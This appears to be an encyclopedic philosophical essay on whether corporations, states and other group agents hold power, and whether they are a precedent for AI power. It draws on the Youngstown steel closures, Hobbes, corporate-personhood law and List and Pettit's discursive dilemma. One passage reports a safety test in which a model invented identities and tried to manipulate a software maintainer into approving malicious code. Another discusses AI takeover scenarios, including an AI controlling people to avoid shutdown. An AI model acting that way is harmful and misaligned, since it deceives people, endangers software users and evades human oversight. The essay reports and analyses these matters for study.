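# Corporations, states and other group agents as precedents for nonhuman power

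## What would make a corporation a precedent for AI power?

People commonly describe corporations, states and government departments as powerful, though none of them is human. Some philosophers take this description literally. They hold that an organized collective can have its own goals and act on them, and they call such a collective a group agent. Lawyers and philosophers have since applied the idea to artificial intelligence (AI), arguing that if a firm can hold power without being human, perhaps a computer system can too. The strength of that argument depends on what it takes to hold power, and on whether firms themselves hold it or only the people inside them do.

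The closure of two steel mills in Youngstown, Ohio, illustrates the difficulty. The United States Steel Corporation announced in November 1979 that it would close the mills, which employed 3,500 people. In *Local 1330, United Steel Workers of America v. United States Steel Corporation*, Chief Judge Edwards (1980) described the preceding two years. Managers at the mills had campaigned to save them. William Kirwan, the superintendent, used a telephone hotline to congratulate crews on production records and profitable months, and he and two colleagues wrote to the Wall Street Journal to protest that the plant was not a drain on the company. The two union locals merged seniority lists, accepted an unpopular shift schedule that saved energy, and let the company combine jobs.

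After the announcement, the unions, the local congressman and Ohio's attorney general sued. They asked the courts to make the company keep the mills running or sell them to a community corporation. The trial judge at first restrained the company, but then found that it had made no enforceable promise and that the mills were unprofitable. He denied all relief, though he wrote that U.S. Steel "should not be permitted to leave the Youngstown area devastated". The appeal court upheld part of his judgment and sent part of the case back (Freeman 2011, *The First of Thousands?*). According to the Center for Constitutional Rights, a later settlement would have let the workers buy and run the plant, but it collapsed when a federal agency withheld the money.

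Kirwan evidently could not prevent the mills from closing. The power to close them more likely lay with David Roderick, the chairman, and his fellow directors, although the trial judge also wrote that obsolescence and market forces required the closure, which might suggest that nobody had much choice. The union contract points to another candidate, the company itself. The contract's severance clause applies when, "in the sole judgment of the Company", the company decides to close a plant, and the clause names no person. The judge drew a similar distinction when he discounted the encouraging statements partly because they came from employees and public relations staff, not from company officers (although the workers' list did include a television statement by Roderick). In that sense, Kirwan was not speaking for U.S. Steel when he talked to the crews. Still, a lawyer would draft the clause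 the same way whether or not "the Company" was anything more than Roderick and his colleagues.

### Power, used and unused

Power here means a capacity to bring about outcomes or to affect what others do. An entity can have this capacity for years without using it. In 1978, U.S. Steel was still running the Youngstown mills but could already have closed them. Most of the effects of this power came before the closure, when the unions gave up shift patterns and separate seniority lists because they knew the company could close the mills.

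*Automatic Authorities* (Lazar 2024) distinguishes "power to" from "power over". Power to is roughly ability: a steel company has the power to make steel. On the usual minimal account, A has power over B when A can get B to do something that B would not otherwise do. Lazar lists three ways to do this: changing how well B's life goes, what options B has, or what B believes and wants. Power over is therefore one part of power in general, the ability to affect another agent's choices or situation.

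Lazar also proposes measuring power by its degree (how large an effect A can have on B), its scope (how much of B's life A can affect) and its concentration (how many people A has power over). U.S. Steel's power was high in degree and scope in Youngstown, where, as the trial judge put it, people had planned their lives around steel. An AI system could instead have slight power over each of a great many people. Lazar imagines someone who can shift each voter's choice by a fraction of a per cent in an evenly split electorate. That person could decide an election despite having negligible power over any one voter.

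The holder of a power is the entity to which the power is correctly attributed, rather than a tool or channel through which it works. Kirwan's hotline was a channel. It is disputed whether U.S. Steel was itself a holder or an elaborate channel for its directors, and people now ask the same sort of question about AI systems and the companies that run them.

### Agents, crowds and legal persons

Lazar restricts power over to agents, and a good deal therefore depends on what an agent is. The philosopher List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, gives a definition with three conditions. An intentional agent is an entity that

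- has representational states, which encode how things are ("beliefs");
- has motivational states, which encode how it would like things to be ("desires" or "goals");
- can interact with its environment on the basis of these states, so that it acts in pursuit of its goals in line with its beliefs.

List's example is a person who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants some, and goes there. The conditions don't include having neurons or feelings, and he thinks animals, robots and organized collectives can all meet them.

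U.S. Steel at least looks like an example. It projected a gross margin of about $32 million at Youngstown for 1980, but a loss of about $9 million after fixed costs. It aimed at profit and closed the mills. People also talk about companies as if they were agents. Flatwater Free Press' *As Tyson leaves Lexington, a church wonders* reported that when Tyson Foods was about to close its beef plant in Lexington, Nebraska, with the loss of 3,212 jobs, a pastor there spoke of hoping that the town's biggest company would change its mind. This can be read as shorthand for the minds of some executives. List takes such talk more literally, and he and Philip Pettit have supported the stronger reading with formal results about groups whose judgments differ from those of their members.

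A group agent is an organized collective that is itself an intentional agent. Most collections of people are not group agents. The pedestrians on a street, for example, have no joint goals, and pretending that they do doesn't help explain anything. Lazar draws a related distinction between groups like Meta, which have an internal structure such as rules for membership or decision-making, and aggregates like the users of Facebook, which have none.

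People who act together are a harder case, because they do share a purpose. In January 1980 the Youngstown steelworkers marched to U.S. Steel's administration building and occupied it for several hours. The Vindicator's *Lawyer recalls effort to keep steel alive* reports that the company then offered to discuss a sale to a worker and community group, but withdrew the offer after the occupation ended. The occupiers had some power while they held the building. On List's account, though, the agents in this kind of joint action are the individuals who take part, as when workers strike or villagers cooperate on a public good. The union local had an elected president and committees, outlasted the march, and could negotiate and sue, so it has a much better claim to be an agent in its own right.

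Group agency is also distinct from legal personhood, though U.S. Steel plausibly had both. A legal person is an entity that the law treats as able to hold rights and duties, whether or not it is human. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, treats this as a status and separates it from legal agency, the ability to create, alter or end rights and duties by acting. A newborn has the status but cannot make a contract. A shell company with no staff and no business has it too, but nothing in the company looks like a belief or a goal. Conversely, an AI agent, meaning an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and acts through software tools or other means, might meet List's three conditions in a country whose law gives it no standing.

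### The argument in three steps

With these terms in place, the argument from precedent goes as follows:

1. Some organizations hold power in their own right.
2. AI systems resemble those organizations in whatever makes (1) true.
3. So AI systems can hold power in their own right.

Whether a corporation is a precedent for AI power depends almost entirely on what one substitutes for "whatever makes (1) true". List substitutes intentional agency, which he thinks can run on biological, social or electronic "hardware", as in human beings, firms and robots respectively. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) likewise treats group agents and AI systems as two examples of a similar phenomenon.

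*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues that policymakers should treat some AI systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, beside people, the state and enterprises. It defends this by pointing to how we already treat states and firms, which it likens to AI systems in position and impact, since AI systems screen job applicants, decide on loans and execute trades with little human involvement. That likeness seems too weak to support the argument. A drought has an enormous impact on a farming town but holds no power over it in the relevant sense. And a bank that installs a loan-scoring system can usually switch it off again, in which case the power obviously belongs to the bank. The paper also cites the systems' "decision-making power over consequential outcomes", but the argument was supposed to establish that the systems, rather than their owners, have that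 power. List's version is more demanding and more likely to work.

A critic can reject (1). Fourie thinks the philosopher Manuel Velasquez has made the strongest sustained objection to it. Velasquez argues that a corporation's actions always originate in its members, and that the corporation merely carries out their intentions, although it also shapes them. People literally have intentions because they have conscious minds, he argues, while collectives have them only "as if", by analogy or because somebody, often a court, has declared that they count as having them. On this view, Roderick and his colleagues held the power in Youngstown, and "U.S. Steel" is a convenient name for the arrangement. This fits common sense, but it doesn't easily explain why a director who had voted the other way, or resigned, might well have changed nothing. It also doesn't easily explain structural power, which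 comes from others' dependence on an actor's ordinary decisions and seems to attach to the firm whoever runs it.

Another critic can accept (1) and reject (2). *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a paper on superintelligence and legal personality, distinguishes corporations, which are aggregations of humans whose decisions can ultimately be traced to people, from AI systems, which are artifacts whose actions may be opaque even to their makers. If firms hold power only because they are made of people who can deliberate and give orders, they are a precedent only for groups of humans. Some critics go further and deny that present AI systems are agents of any kind. Fourie cites the enactivists, who tie agency to the way living things maintain themselves. They hold that an agent must draw its own boundaries, have norms that come from its own conditions of existence, and actively regulate its exchanges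 with its surroundings. Two of them, Barandiaran and Almendros, conclude that current large language models do not meet these conditions.

List concedes that people constitute a group agent but typically only cause an AI system to exist, as designers or operators. But he thinks this makes AI systems potentially more independent than firms, because a firm can act only when some of its members do, while an AI system may run with little or no human input. This difference can therefore count for or against step 2, depending on whether a firm's human members give it its power or cast doubt on whether that power is the firm's own.

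### Power without the precedent

The conclusion could be true even if (1) is false. Velasquez's objection attributes the corporation's power to its members, but an AI system has no members. One could attribute the system's power to its designers or owners instead, but that would require a separate argument that they control the system, which may succeed for one system and fail for another.

Lazar makes a similar case for AI power without appealing to corporations. If a system only applies rules that people wrote in advance, or if its designers or operators effectively control it, those people hold the power and the system is their tool. If its behaviour comes from its own learning, and it works at a speed and scale beyond their effective control, perhaps the system itself exercises power. His rough test is that A very likely has power over B if A can substantially affect B, could do otherwise,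 and is not under another agent's effective control. He thinks dialogue systems such as ChatGPT and Claude are fairly clear cases. They may be less clear than he suggests, because in the same chapter he describes how companies use a model's refusals to govern its users, which makes the model sound more like the companies' tool.

A test that Fourie describes shows how an AI can meet some of the conditions for power without meeting others. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, researched the people who maintained a piece of software, invented several identities, and tried to talk one of the maintainers into approving malicious code. The model was trying to get a person to do what he or she would not otherwise have done. But power requires the ability to succeed, and the testers could presumably have ended the run. If the model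 had been able to succeed and nobody could have stopped it, it would be hard to say who else held the power.

A defender of AI power thus doesn't need to appeal to the corporation. But if (1) is true, the corporation is an actual case of a nonhuman holding power. Being an individual human would then not be a condition for holding power, and a sceptic about AI would have to name some other condition that firms meet and AI systems do not.

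### What follows from having power

Saying that something holds power does not imply that it is conscious, has rights, or is to blame for what it does. Lazar notes that the conditions for exercising power are quite different from those for being a moral agent or sentient. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues likewise say that their claim is about function and does not imply personhood or consciousness. List distinguishes intentional agency from moral agency, which he regards as more demanding. A fox, for example, has goals and acts on them, but people don't hold it morally responsible.

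People do not necessarily lose whatever power AI systems gain. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, by the philosopher Bales, examines a quick argument that AI systems will acquire power and that, because more power for one party means less for another, humans will end up with less. Bales finds that the argument confuses power to do things with power over others. People usually expect AI systems to seek power because resources such as money and technology are useful for almost any goal. That reason concerns power to do things, which need not come at anyone's expense. For example, a researcher who cures cancer gains wealth, and patients gain years in which to do things. Illegitimate power over others, which Bales calls domination, always comes at someone's expense. (He specifies "illegitimate" to exclude cases like a basketball coach who directs the players with their consent and for their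 good.) Domination can exist even when nobody exercises it, as with U.S. Steel's hold on Youngstown in 1978.

Bales then asks how AI power might still disempower people, assuming that AI systems gain a great deal of power and do not care about human flourishing. Besides domination, he considers incapacitation, in which people lose the ability to build decent lives, and disenfranchisement, in which humanity loses its influence over the direction of civilization. AI systems might seek control over people to use their labour or to avoid being shut down by them. They might also take resources that people need. But Bales finds that the argument from control applies only to systems of intermediate ability, because a weak system could not control people and a very strong one would have little use for their labour and little to fear from them. Even a system of intermediate ability might gain more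 from trade than from force, as countries often do. He concludes that the worst outcomes require extremely strong forms of AI empowerment, and that the case for expecting those remains speculative.

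## Why does the law treat corporations and states as persons?

Lawyers on both sides at Youngstown understood "the Company" in the union contract to mean U.S. Steel, which could own mills, sign contracts and go to court in its own name, much as a human being can. This legal status does not by itself show that a corporation holds power in its own right. Lawmakers and judges have given the same status to monasteries, railways and even a river, usually for reasons that had little to do with how powerful they were.

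### Bodies without souls

Roman law let some groups hold property in common. The jurist Gaius wrote around AD 161 that forming such a body depended on statutes, senate decrees and imperial rulings. *La tradición canónica sobre la responsabilidad penal de universitates y collegia* (Viejo-Ximénez, 2022) reports that medieval jurists read the Roman text as allowing a recognized society to have common property, a common chest, a seal and an official to represent it. The Romans may not have thought of such a body as a person. In *The Historic Background of Corporate Legal Personality*, the American philosopher John Dewey (1926) cites the English legal historian F. W. Maitland, who admitted that no Roman text directly calls a corporate body a person.

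The idea of a fictitious person came from church lawyers. It was useful to monasteries because monks who had sworn poverty could own nothing, while their monastery could own land and outlive them all. Sinibaldo Fieschi, a canon lawyer who became Pope Innocent IV in 1243, applied the idea to whether the Church could punish a whole group, such as the clergy of a cathedral, for a crime. He reasoned that such a group is only a name in law, with no body or will, and so cannot commit a crime. Viejo-Ximénez quotes his conclusion that only the wrongdoers, and not the corporate body, can be accused or punished.

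The better-known maxim that a corporation has no soul, and so neither sins nor suffers punishment, comes from a later writer, Guillaume Durand. Other canonists disagreed with both men. The standard commentary on Gratian's collection of church law stated that a corporate body can commit a crime, though it seldom does, and that the Church may punish both the body and its members. Canon law recognized corporate guilt until 1983.

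Dewey suspects that Innocent's doctrine served the power of the papacy. Nobody would have minded much if a pope excommunicated a cathedral chapter as a single entity, but people would have minded if he excommunicated every member. Innocent's own words fit Dewey's suspicion poorly, since they confine punishment to the guilty, and Viejo-Ximénez finds that the canonists worried mainly about members who had done nothing wrong. On either reading, the argument was about who should bear a penalty. A town or a cathedral chapter could cause a pope serious trouble whether or not he thought it had a soul.

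### How a state can act

Thomas Hobbes applied the idea to the state in *Leviathan* (1651). He held that states make laws and declare war, yet he thought a state with no sovereign was "but a word, without substance". Skinner (1999), in *Hobbes and the Purely Artificial Person of the State*, reconstructs how Hobbes reconciled these views through a theory of attributed action, in which an action can count as yours although somebody else performed it. Roman law supplied a model, since a shipowner who appointed a captain could be liable for what the captain did.

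Hobbes sets out the theory in chapter 16, *Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated*, in terms borrowed from the theatre. An actor speaks or acts for another. The author owns those words and actions, having given the actor the right to perform them, and Hobbes calls this right authority. An agreement that the actor has authority to make binds the author as if he had made it himself, but only within the limits of the actor's commission. If the actor only pretends to have authority, the agreement binds the actor alone.

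U.S. Steel's directors had the authority to run the company, but the superintendent of its Youngstown mills had no authority to promise that the mills would stay open, so only the directors' decision counted as the company's.

Some things can have a representative but cannot appoint one. Hobbes's examples are a church, a hospital and a bridge. An overseer can act for a bridge, but he gets his authority from the bridge's owner. Hobbes thought that an idol "is nothing", yet pagan gods held land in the same way, through priests whom the state had authorized.

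A crowd of people is also unable to act as one, because it is many people with many wills. It becomes a single person, Hobbes argues, when every one of them authorizes the same representative, who may be one man or an assembly that decides by majority. Their unity lies in the representative, and they have none before he is appointed. Skinner stresses that the person created in this way is the state. The sovereign only represents it and holds power as one holds an office, so when a king makes a law, the law is the state's act. The subjects, having authorized the king, must own what he does. Shah (2026), in *Skinner's Hobbes and the Person of the State*, draws out the harsh consequence that a subject who complains of injury by the sovereign is complaining of something he himself authorized. (Shah also notes that Skinner has revised parts of his reading, and Skinner now accepts David Runciman's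 view that Hobbes's state is a person only by fiction.)

The philosopher Joel Feinberg objected to the idea of attributed action. Suppose a master orders his servant to give money to a stranger. Hobbes would attribute the payment to the master. Feinberg replied that the financial result may be the same as if the master had paid, but the master did not act, because the servant did. Skinner answers that Hobbes needs only a weaker claim, that the master must take responsibility for the payment as though he had made it.

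I think that answer succeeds, but it also makes authorization poor evidence of power. Authorization establishes who must answer for an act, not who was able to perform it. Otherwise a bridge would have the power to hire masons whenever its overseer hired some. Hobbes's state is strong because its subjects also hand over their "power and strength" to the sovereign and obey him. A government in exile, by contrast, may keep the authority to sign treaties for its country but be unable to collect taxes there.

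### Four theories of the corporation

Lawyers who applied such ideas to business companies disagreed about what a corporation is, and their answers place its power in different hands.

The fiction theory, which descends from Innocent, holds that a corporation is a name used for legal convenience and that any power exercised under the name belongs to human beings. Dewey points out that this theory often helped corporations. He remarks that "it is very convenient to do business as a fiction" when a thing without a soul cannot be guilty of a wrong and the "real" persons behind a large company may be thousands of scattered shareholders whom a court can hardly reach.

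On the concession theory, a corporation has only the legal powers that the state grants it. Dewey traces this theory to the rise of national states, whose rulers saw guilds, communes and religious congregations as rivals. Its supporters can accept that a corporation is real, as long as the state grants its legal power and may set conditions on it. The theory explains a company's charter better than its influence. U.S. Steel's hold over Youngstown, for example, came from the town's need for jobs, not from government permission to own steel mills. The theory also cannot account for the state's own powers, since no higher authority exists to grant them.

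The aggregate theory identifies the corporation with its members, who jointly hold its rights and its power. In the 1880s the corporate attorney John Norton Pomeroy used it to argue that a statute violating a corporation's rights must also violate those of the people who compose it. Dewey's example of married women, who could not make contracts under the old common law, is awkward for the theory. A court might have refused to let several married women form a corporation, but if they had formed one, hardly anyone would have denied that it could make contracts. The group would then have had a legal power that no member had outside it. The example is not quite decisive, because Dewey himself describes the result as a new right of the members, and a defender of the theory could say the same.

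Only the real entity theory attributes power to the corporation itself. The German jurist Otto von Gierke held that an organized group is a living organism and a real person with a will of its own, which the law recognizes but does not create. Maitland introduced this view to English readers, and *A matter of discretion*, a paper on American legal thought between 1890 and 1929, describes how he and Gierke inspired scholars in the United States, including Dewey. Of the four theories, this one is the closest to List's account of group agents, although List requires a group agent to have beliefs and goals and does not require it to be an organism.

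### Dewey's way out

Dewey argued that the whole dispute rested on a mistake, because in law "person" means whatever the law makes it mean. He proposed to use the word only as a synonym for "right-and-duty-bearing unit", Maitland's term for the corporation. We call a wine dry without supposing that it shares the properties of dry solids. Likewise, when common law judges called an illegitimate child the son of nobody, they meant that he lacked the rights of an heir, not that he had no biological father.

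The other theorists had assumed that the law can properly give rights only to things with some inner nature, such as a will. They therefore had to find a nature common to adults, infants, charitable foundations and states, or else call some of these fictitious persons. Dewey preferred to define a legal person by what changes when a thing has rights and duties. He argued that trees are not legal persons because they behave the same with or without rights, whereas people and companies act differently depending on their rights and duties.

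In 2017 New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person, which poses a problem for that explanation. The river presumably flows as it did before, but the law changed how people may treat it. The case supports Dewey's main claim, that the law can make anything a person, but somewhat weakens his remarks about trees.

His historical evidence is more persuasive. The English writer Ernest Barker insisted that the state is a person because he wanted it to answer in court for what its servants did. The French jurist Léon Duguit wanted much the same accountability but denied that the state is a person. Some people called trade unions persons to make them liable for damages, while others called them mere collections of individuals to make collective bargaining harder. If people can use one theory for opposite ends, and can also pursue the same end with opposing theories, then accepting one of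 the theories settles very little about rights and duties.

None of this shows that corporations lack wills or power. Dewey accepted that people who organize for a common purpose create something different from the individuals involved, but he saw no reason why that should decide whether it is a legal person. His argument also implies that legal personality can't decide whether an organization has a will. Legal personality may still be weak evidence that a group can respond in an organized way. Courts find it useful to fine companies and hold them to contracts partly because companies respond in this way, and there would be little point in trying this with a crowd of strangers.

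### What the American courts decided

None of the three U.S. Supreme Court cases that people usually credit with turning corporations into persons quite did so.

In *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819), the US Supreme Court ruled against New Hampshire's attempt to change the college's charter, because the charter was a contract and the Constitution forbade the state to impair it. Chief Justice John Marshall described a corporation as "an artificial being, invisible, intangible, and existing only in contemplation of law". The historians Lamoreaux and Novak regard his principle that corporations are creations of the law as the governing rule until well into the twentieth century. Corporations could hold property and go to court in a collective name, but they never had all the rights of human beings.

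*Santa Clara County v. Southern Pacific Railroad* (1886) is the source of a more persistent legend. The Fourteenth Amendment, which Congress proposed after the Civil War, forbids a state to deny any person the equal protection of the laws. Railroads argued that this clause covered them. *Rights of Corporations* recounts that in an earlier case, settled out of court, their lawyer Roscoe Conkling had claimed that the amendment's real purpose was to protect against oppressive state laws generally, not just to protect freed slaves. The Court decided *Santa Clara* on narrower grounds. A California board had included railroad fences in a tax assessment without the authority to assess them. LexPlug's *Santa Clara Cty. v. Southern Pac. R.R* explains that the whole assessment was void because nobody could separate the value of the fences from the rest.

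The published report of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Santa Clara County v. Southern Pacific Railroad Company* opens with the famous statement that the "defendant Corporations are persons" under the equal protection clause. The court reporter, Bancroft Davis, wrote this in the summary printed above the opinion. He based it on a remark by Chief Justice Morrison Waite, who had told the lawyers that the judges didn't want to hear argument on whether the clause applied because they all agreed that it did.

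In a legal history of the episode, Harkins calls this the "Erroneous Headnote that Became Law". The headnote summarized the decision wrongly, but Davis does not seem to have invented the judges' opinion, and he checked his wording with Waite before publishing it. The Court adopted the rule two years later in *Pembina Consolidated Silver Mining Co. v. Pennsylvania*, where Justice Stephen Field wrote that "person" in the amendment includes a private corporation.

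In *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* (2010), the Court held that the government may not restrict what corporations spend independently on political speech. *Corporate Person-hood and Constitutional Rights for Corporations* describes a prominent criticism that the Court relied on corporate personhood in this and similar cases, but the majority opinion does not mention the doctrine. The majority argued that the value of speech doesn't depend on who the speaker is, and that an association should not lose its protection by taking corporate form. The second argument is close to the aggregate theory. The ruling gave rich and poor companies the same right to spend their money on political speech, but it did not give them any money.

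### Legal powers and power in society

The legal powers to own, contract and sue let their holder change somebody's rights or duties, so each can amount to power over others. For example, a company that owns a block of flats may be able to evict a tenant. How much this matters depends on what the company owns, who needs it, and whether a court will enforce the company's claims.

A shell company has these legal powers from the day it is registered. It can buy land and sue its debtors just as U.S. Steel can, but while it has no assets or business, nobody needs to take notice of it. Its owner might later use it to hold a mine on which a whole town depends. The shell would then matter a lot, and it might hide the owner's name or shield him from debts, but he would still make the decisions. In the terms used earlier, the shell looks like a channel for his power.

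British trade unions were in nearly the opposite position around 1900. The Amalgamated Society of Railway Servants was not a corporation, but it had members, officers and funds, and it supported a strike on the Taff Vale Railway in South Wales. When the railway company sued, the union argued that it could not be sued because it was neither a corporation nor an individual. The House of Lords rejected this argument in 1901. The union had evidently managed to disrupt a railway while its legal status was in doubt, and it would have preferred less legal status.

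Legal personhood is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for power in society. It shows that something nonhuman can have legal powers, and that courts can manage such an arrangement for centuries without agreeing on what the thing is. A legislature could also grant legal personhood to an AI system, which might then own property and sue people while having no more influence than a shell company. To show that U.S. Steel itself held the power to close the mills, one would have to examine how it reached decisions, beyond what its charter said, and whether those decisions were ever more than the decisions of the people who took part.

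## Can a group hold beliefs and goals that its members do not?

Hobbes's sovereign could be an assembly that decides by majority. But majority voting can commit a group to contradictory views even when every member's views are consistent. To avoid this, a group must sometimes overrule what most of its members think on a question, and it may act on a conclusion that none of them accepts. Philosophers who believe in group agents emphasize this possibility because a group in that position seems to have a view of its own.

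### A decision that nobody supports

Legal scholars first noticed the problem in courts with several judges. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, extended it to groups in general. In one of their examples, three workers at an employee-owned company must decide whether to give up a pay rise so that the company can buy a guard against electrocution. They agree that the sacrifice is worth making if and only if the danger is serious, the guard would work, and they could each bear the loss of pay.

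| | Is the danger serious? | Would the guard work? | Is the loss bearable? | Give up the pay rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee A | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Employee B | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Employee C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each of the three employees rejects a different premise, so all of them oppose giving up their pay rise to buy the guard. Yet each premise has the support of two employees. If the company votes only on the final question, the employees keep their pay rise. If it votes on the premises and draws the conclusion from them, it buys the guard, although no employee thinks it should. If it votes on all four questions, it contradicts itself by accepting the premises and rejecting the conclusion that follows from them. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma, because a group cannot always follow its members' majority view on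 each question and also be rational as a whole.

The pattern in the table is an extreme one. Three people can answer three yes-or-no questions in 512 different ways, and a company that votes on the premises would buy the guard in 64 of them. In 42 of those 64 cases most of the employees would oppose the purchase, but in only six would all three oppose it. (Real opinions aren't spread evenly over the 512 combinations, so these figures don't tell us how often the problem occurs.)

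A group can also face the dilemma over time, without voting on several questions at once. List and Pettit imagine a political party that announces in January, after a majority vote, that it will cut taxes. In June another majority vote commits it to raising defence spending. When the party decides in September whether to cut spending elsewhere, its earlier announcements limit what it can sensibly say, whatever most members now think about those cuts. It could revise one of the announcements, but it can't ignore them if it wants people to take its programme seriously.

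### Why a better voting rule does not help

List and Pettit proved that replacing majority voting with any other rule of a broad kind would not solve the problem. Their theorem covers any group of at least two people judging a set of propositions that includes two independent propositions, P and Q, together with "both P and Q" and its denial. In a breach of contract case, for example, P might be that there was a valid contract and Q that the defendant's behaviour would have breached such a contract. The defendant is liable if and only if both are true.

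The theorem assumes that each person's judgments are rational in three respects, and it demands the same of the group's judgments. They must be

- complete: for every proposition, one accepts either it or its denial;
- consistent: one never accepts both;
- deductively closed: one accepts whatever follows from the other things one accepts.

A rule for turning individual judgments into group judgments should also meet three conditions. Universal domain means the rule works for every possible combination of rational individual judgments. Anonymity means it makes no difference which member holds which views. Systematicity means the group's verdict on a proposition depends only on who accepts that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition. The theorem is that no rule can meet all three conditions and always produce group judgments that are complete, consistent and deductively closed.

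The conditions clash because anonymity and systematicity together require the group to give the same verdict on any two propositions that have the same number of supporters. Suppose one judge finds a valid contract but no breach, another finds a breach but no valid contract, and the third finds both. Universal domain requires the rule to handle this case. Two judges accept that there was a valid contract, two accept that there was a breach, and two accept that there was not both. The court must therefore accept all three statements or reject all three. If it accepts them, it contradicts itself. If it rejects them, completeness forces it to accept that there was both a valid contract and a breach, which implies the valid contract it has rejected.

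This argument does not depend on the size of the majority, so a two-thirds rule also fails, as does a perverse rule under which the minority wins. It does not depend on there being three judges either. Adding pairs of judges, one who accepts both P and Q and one who accepts neither, extends it to any larger odd number, because each pair adds one supporter to each of the three statements. With an even number, if half the judges accept "both P and Q" and the other half deny it, a head count can't favour either side.

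Systematicity is the easiest of the conditions to question, and List and Pettit admit that it is demanding. A court, for example, has an obvious reason to treat liability differently from the findings that determine it. The theorem is therefore less alarming than it might sound, since it mainly shows that groups must give up at least one of the conditions.

### What groups give up

Some groups avoid the problem because their members don't disagree too widely, which amounts to giving up universal domain. If the members can be lined up so that, on every question, everyone who answers yes stands to one side of everyone who answers no, and their number is odd, then majority voting always yields the views of the person in the middle. The group's views are then consistent because that person's views are. The three employees can't be lined up this way because a line has only two ends, and each of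 them would have to stand at one, being the only person to reject a particular premise.

A group can instead give up anonymity and let one person, or a few, decide. List and Pettit think the directors of many companies have implicit authority to keep the company's judgments coherent, though shareholders may revolt. Or a group can give up completeness and endorse only what nearly everybody accepts. With four questions, as in the table, requiring more than three quarters support on each guarantees consistency. In a group of three, that means unanimity. The company would then refuse the sacrifice but have no view on any of the reasons for it. List and Pettit warn that most groups that waited for such wide agreement would never get anything done.

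The company that votes on its premises gives up systematicity, because it lets its answers to some questions determine its answer to another. This works only if the members agree on which questions come first. An employee who is sure that the sacrifice would be a mistake might reason backwards and conclude that one of the premises is false. List and Pettit also consider groups that tolerate contradictions or do not draw the consequences of their own judgments, but doubt that such judgments could guide action.

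Among groups that avoid contradictions and accept the consequences of their judgments, only those that vote on premises can end up with a set of views that no member holds. Under the other options, at least in their pure form, some member agrees with everything the group accepts. If the members can be ordered along a line, that member is the person in the middle, and if one person is in charge, it is that person. Under the three-quarters rule, fewer than a quarter of the members dissent from any one of the four judgments, so at least one member dissents from none. The discursive dilemma is therefore evidence about groups that reason from premises, such as some courts and committees, but it doesn't support the idea that a firm with a single owner believes things its owner doesn't.

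When a group votes on premises, you may not be able to work out its view on a question from its members' views on that question alone. Suppose all three employees oppose the sacrifice because they consider the danger trivial. They give the same answers to the final question as in the table, but now the company doesn't buy the guard. To work out the company's judgment, you need to know what the employees think about all the linked questions.

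One set of facts supervenes on another if the first cannot differ unless the second does. The company's judgments supervene on its employees' judgments together with its voting rule, so they require no separate group mind. *Group Agency and Supervenience* calls this relation "setwise" rather than "proposition-wise" because the company's judgment on one question can depend on the employees' judgments on several. The company can therefore disagree with every employee about whether to buy the guard.

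### Whose decision is it?

In 1979 the American philosopher Peter French based an argument for corporate agency on what he called a corporation's internal decision structure, rather than on a theorem about voting. This structure includes a chart of posts and levels of authority, and rules for telling the corporation's decisions from those of individual employees. When people act within the structure, it combines their intentions and acts into a corporate decision. French concluded that a corporation can intend things.

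Critics object that the chart often differs from how people in a company really make decisions, and that a structure may identify an organization's behaviour without establishing that the organization intended it. The second objection seems more serious. Hobbes's overseer acts for the bridge under recognized rules, but the bridge intends nothing, so French needs a further reason to think that a corporation has attitudes. The discursive dilemma supplies part of that reason, because a company that reasons from premises has to keep its own judgments coherent, and it won't do that by adopting its members' views question by question.

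The dilemma concerns judgments, but a group agent also needs goals. *The Ontology of Social Agency* (Stoutland 2008) gives the example of a corporation that aims at a certain level of sales next year although no member shares that aim, perhaps because the figure is a compromise between managers who each wanted a different one. This example is less convincing than the case of the guard. Once the managers have agreed on a figure, they will presumably plan for it and worry about missing it, and in that sense they have adopted it. The company's goal differs from what any of them would have chosen alone, but that is true of most compromises, such as a married couple's decision about where to go on holiday.

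Stoutland's better argument is that an agent can intend only its own actions. Only a corporation can declare a dividend on its shares. A director can intend to vote for the dividend, or hope that the vote will pass, but she cannot declare it. So if anybody intends to declare the dividend, it must be the corporation. An individualist might answer that, strictly speaking, nobody intends it. The directors each intend to vote, and the law counts enough votes as a declaration. Stoutland would reply that the board declares the dividend for a reason, and that acting for a reason is acting intentionally. He also anticipates the suggestion that the board's members do all the work, and answers that the board is itself a social agent. That is unlikely to persuade an individualist, who doubts that boards are agents for the same reason he doubts that corporations are.

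### Do we need group agents to explain what groups do?

List has an argument for group agency that doesn't depend on any puzzle about voting:

1. We can't make sense of the behaviour of some organized groups without treating them as intentional agents.
2. If we can't explain an entity's behaviour without ascribing some property to it, we have a provisional justification for assuming that it has the property.
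3. So we have a provisional justification for assuming that those groups are intentional agents.

List supports the first premise with examples from social science. Economists model firms as rational agents, and he suggests that a profit-maximizing firm may fit their picture of a self-interested agent better than any human being. Scholars of international relations have modelled the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War as two players in a game. He supports the second premise with an example from physics, where we believe in electromagnetic fields because we can't explain certain phenomena without them. This justification is provisional, because scientists may revise a theory or there may be some special reason to doubt it.

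How strictly one reads "can't" matters a great deal. U.S. Steel's pursuit of profit explains the closure of the Youngstown mills more easily than the biography of each director does, and a different board would quite possibly have closed them too. In practice, we need to treat firms as agents. But someone who knew the voting rule and how A, B and C would vote could predict the purchase of the guard without mentioning what the company believed. List could answer that such a prediction misses a pattern, because the company buys the guard under 64 different combinations of votes and a salesman only needs to know what it has decided.

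That seems right, but it supports the first premise only if "can't" means "can't in practice", and the second premise looks weaker on that reading. For example, an engineer may find it impractical to calculate how a metal ring moves without treating its mass as if it lay at the centre, where there is no metal. If "can't" means that no explanation in terms of individuals is possible even in principle, the second premise is much more plausible, but the example of the guard no longer supports the first.

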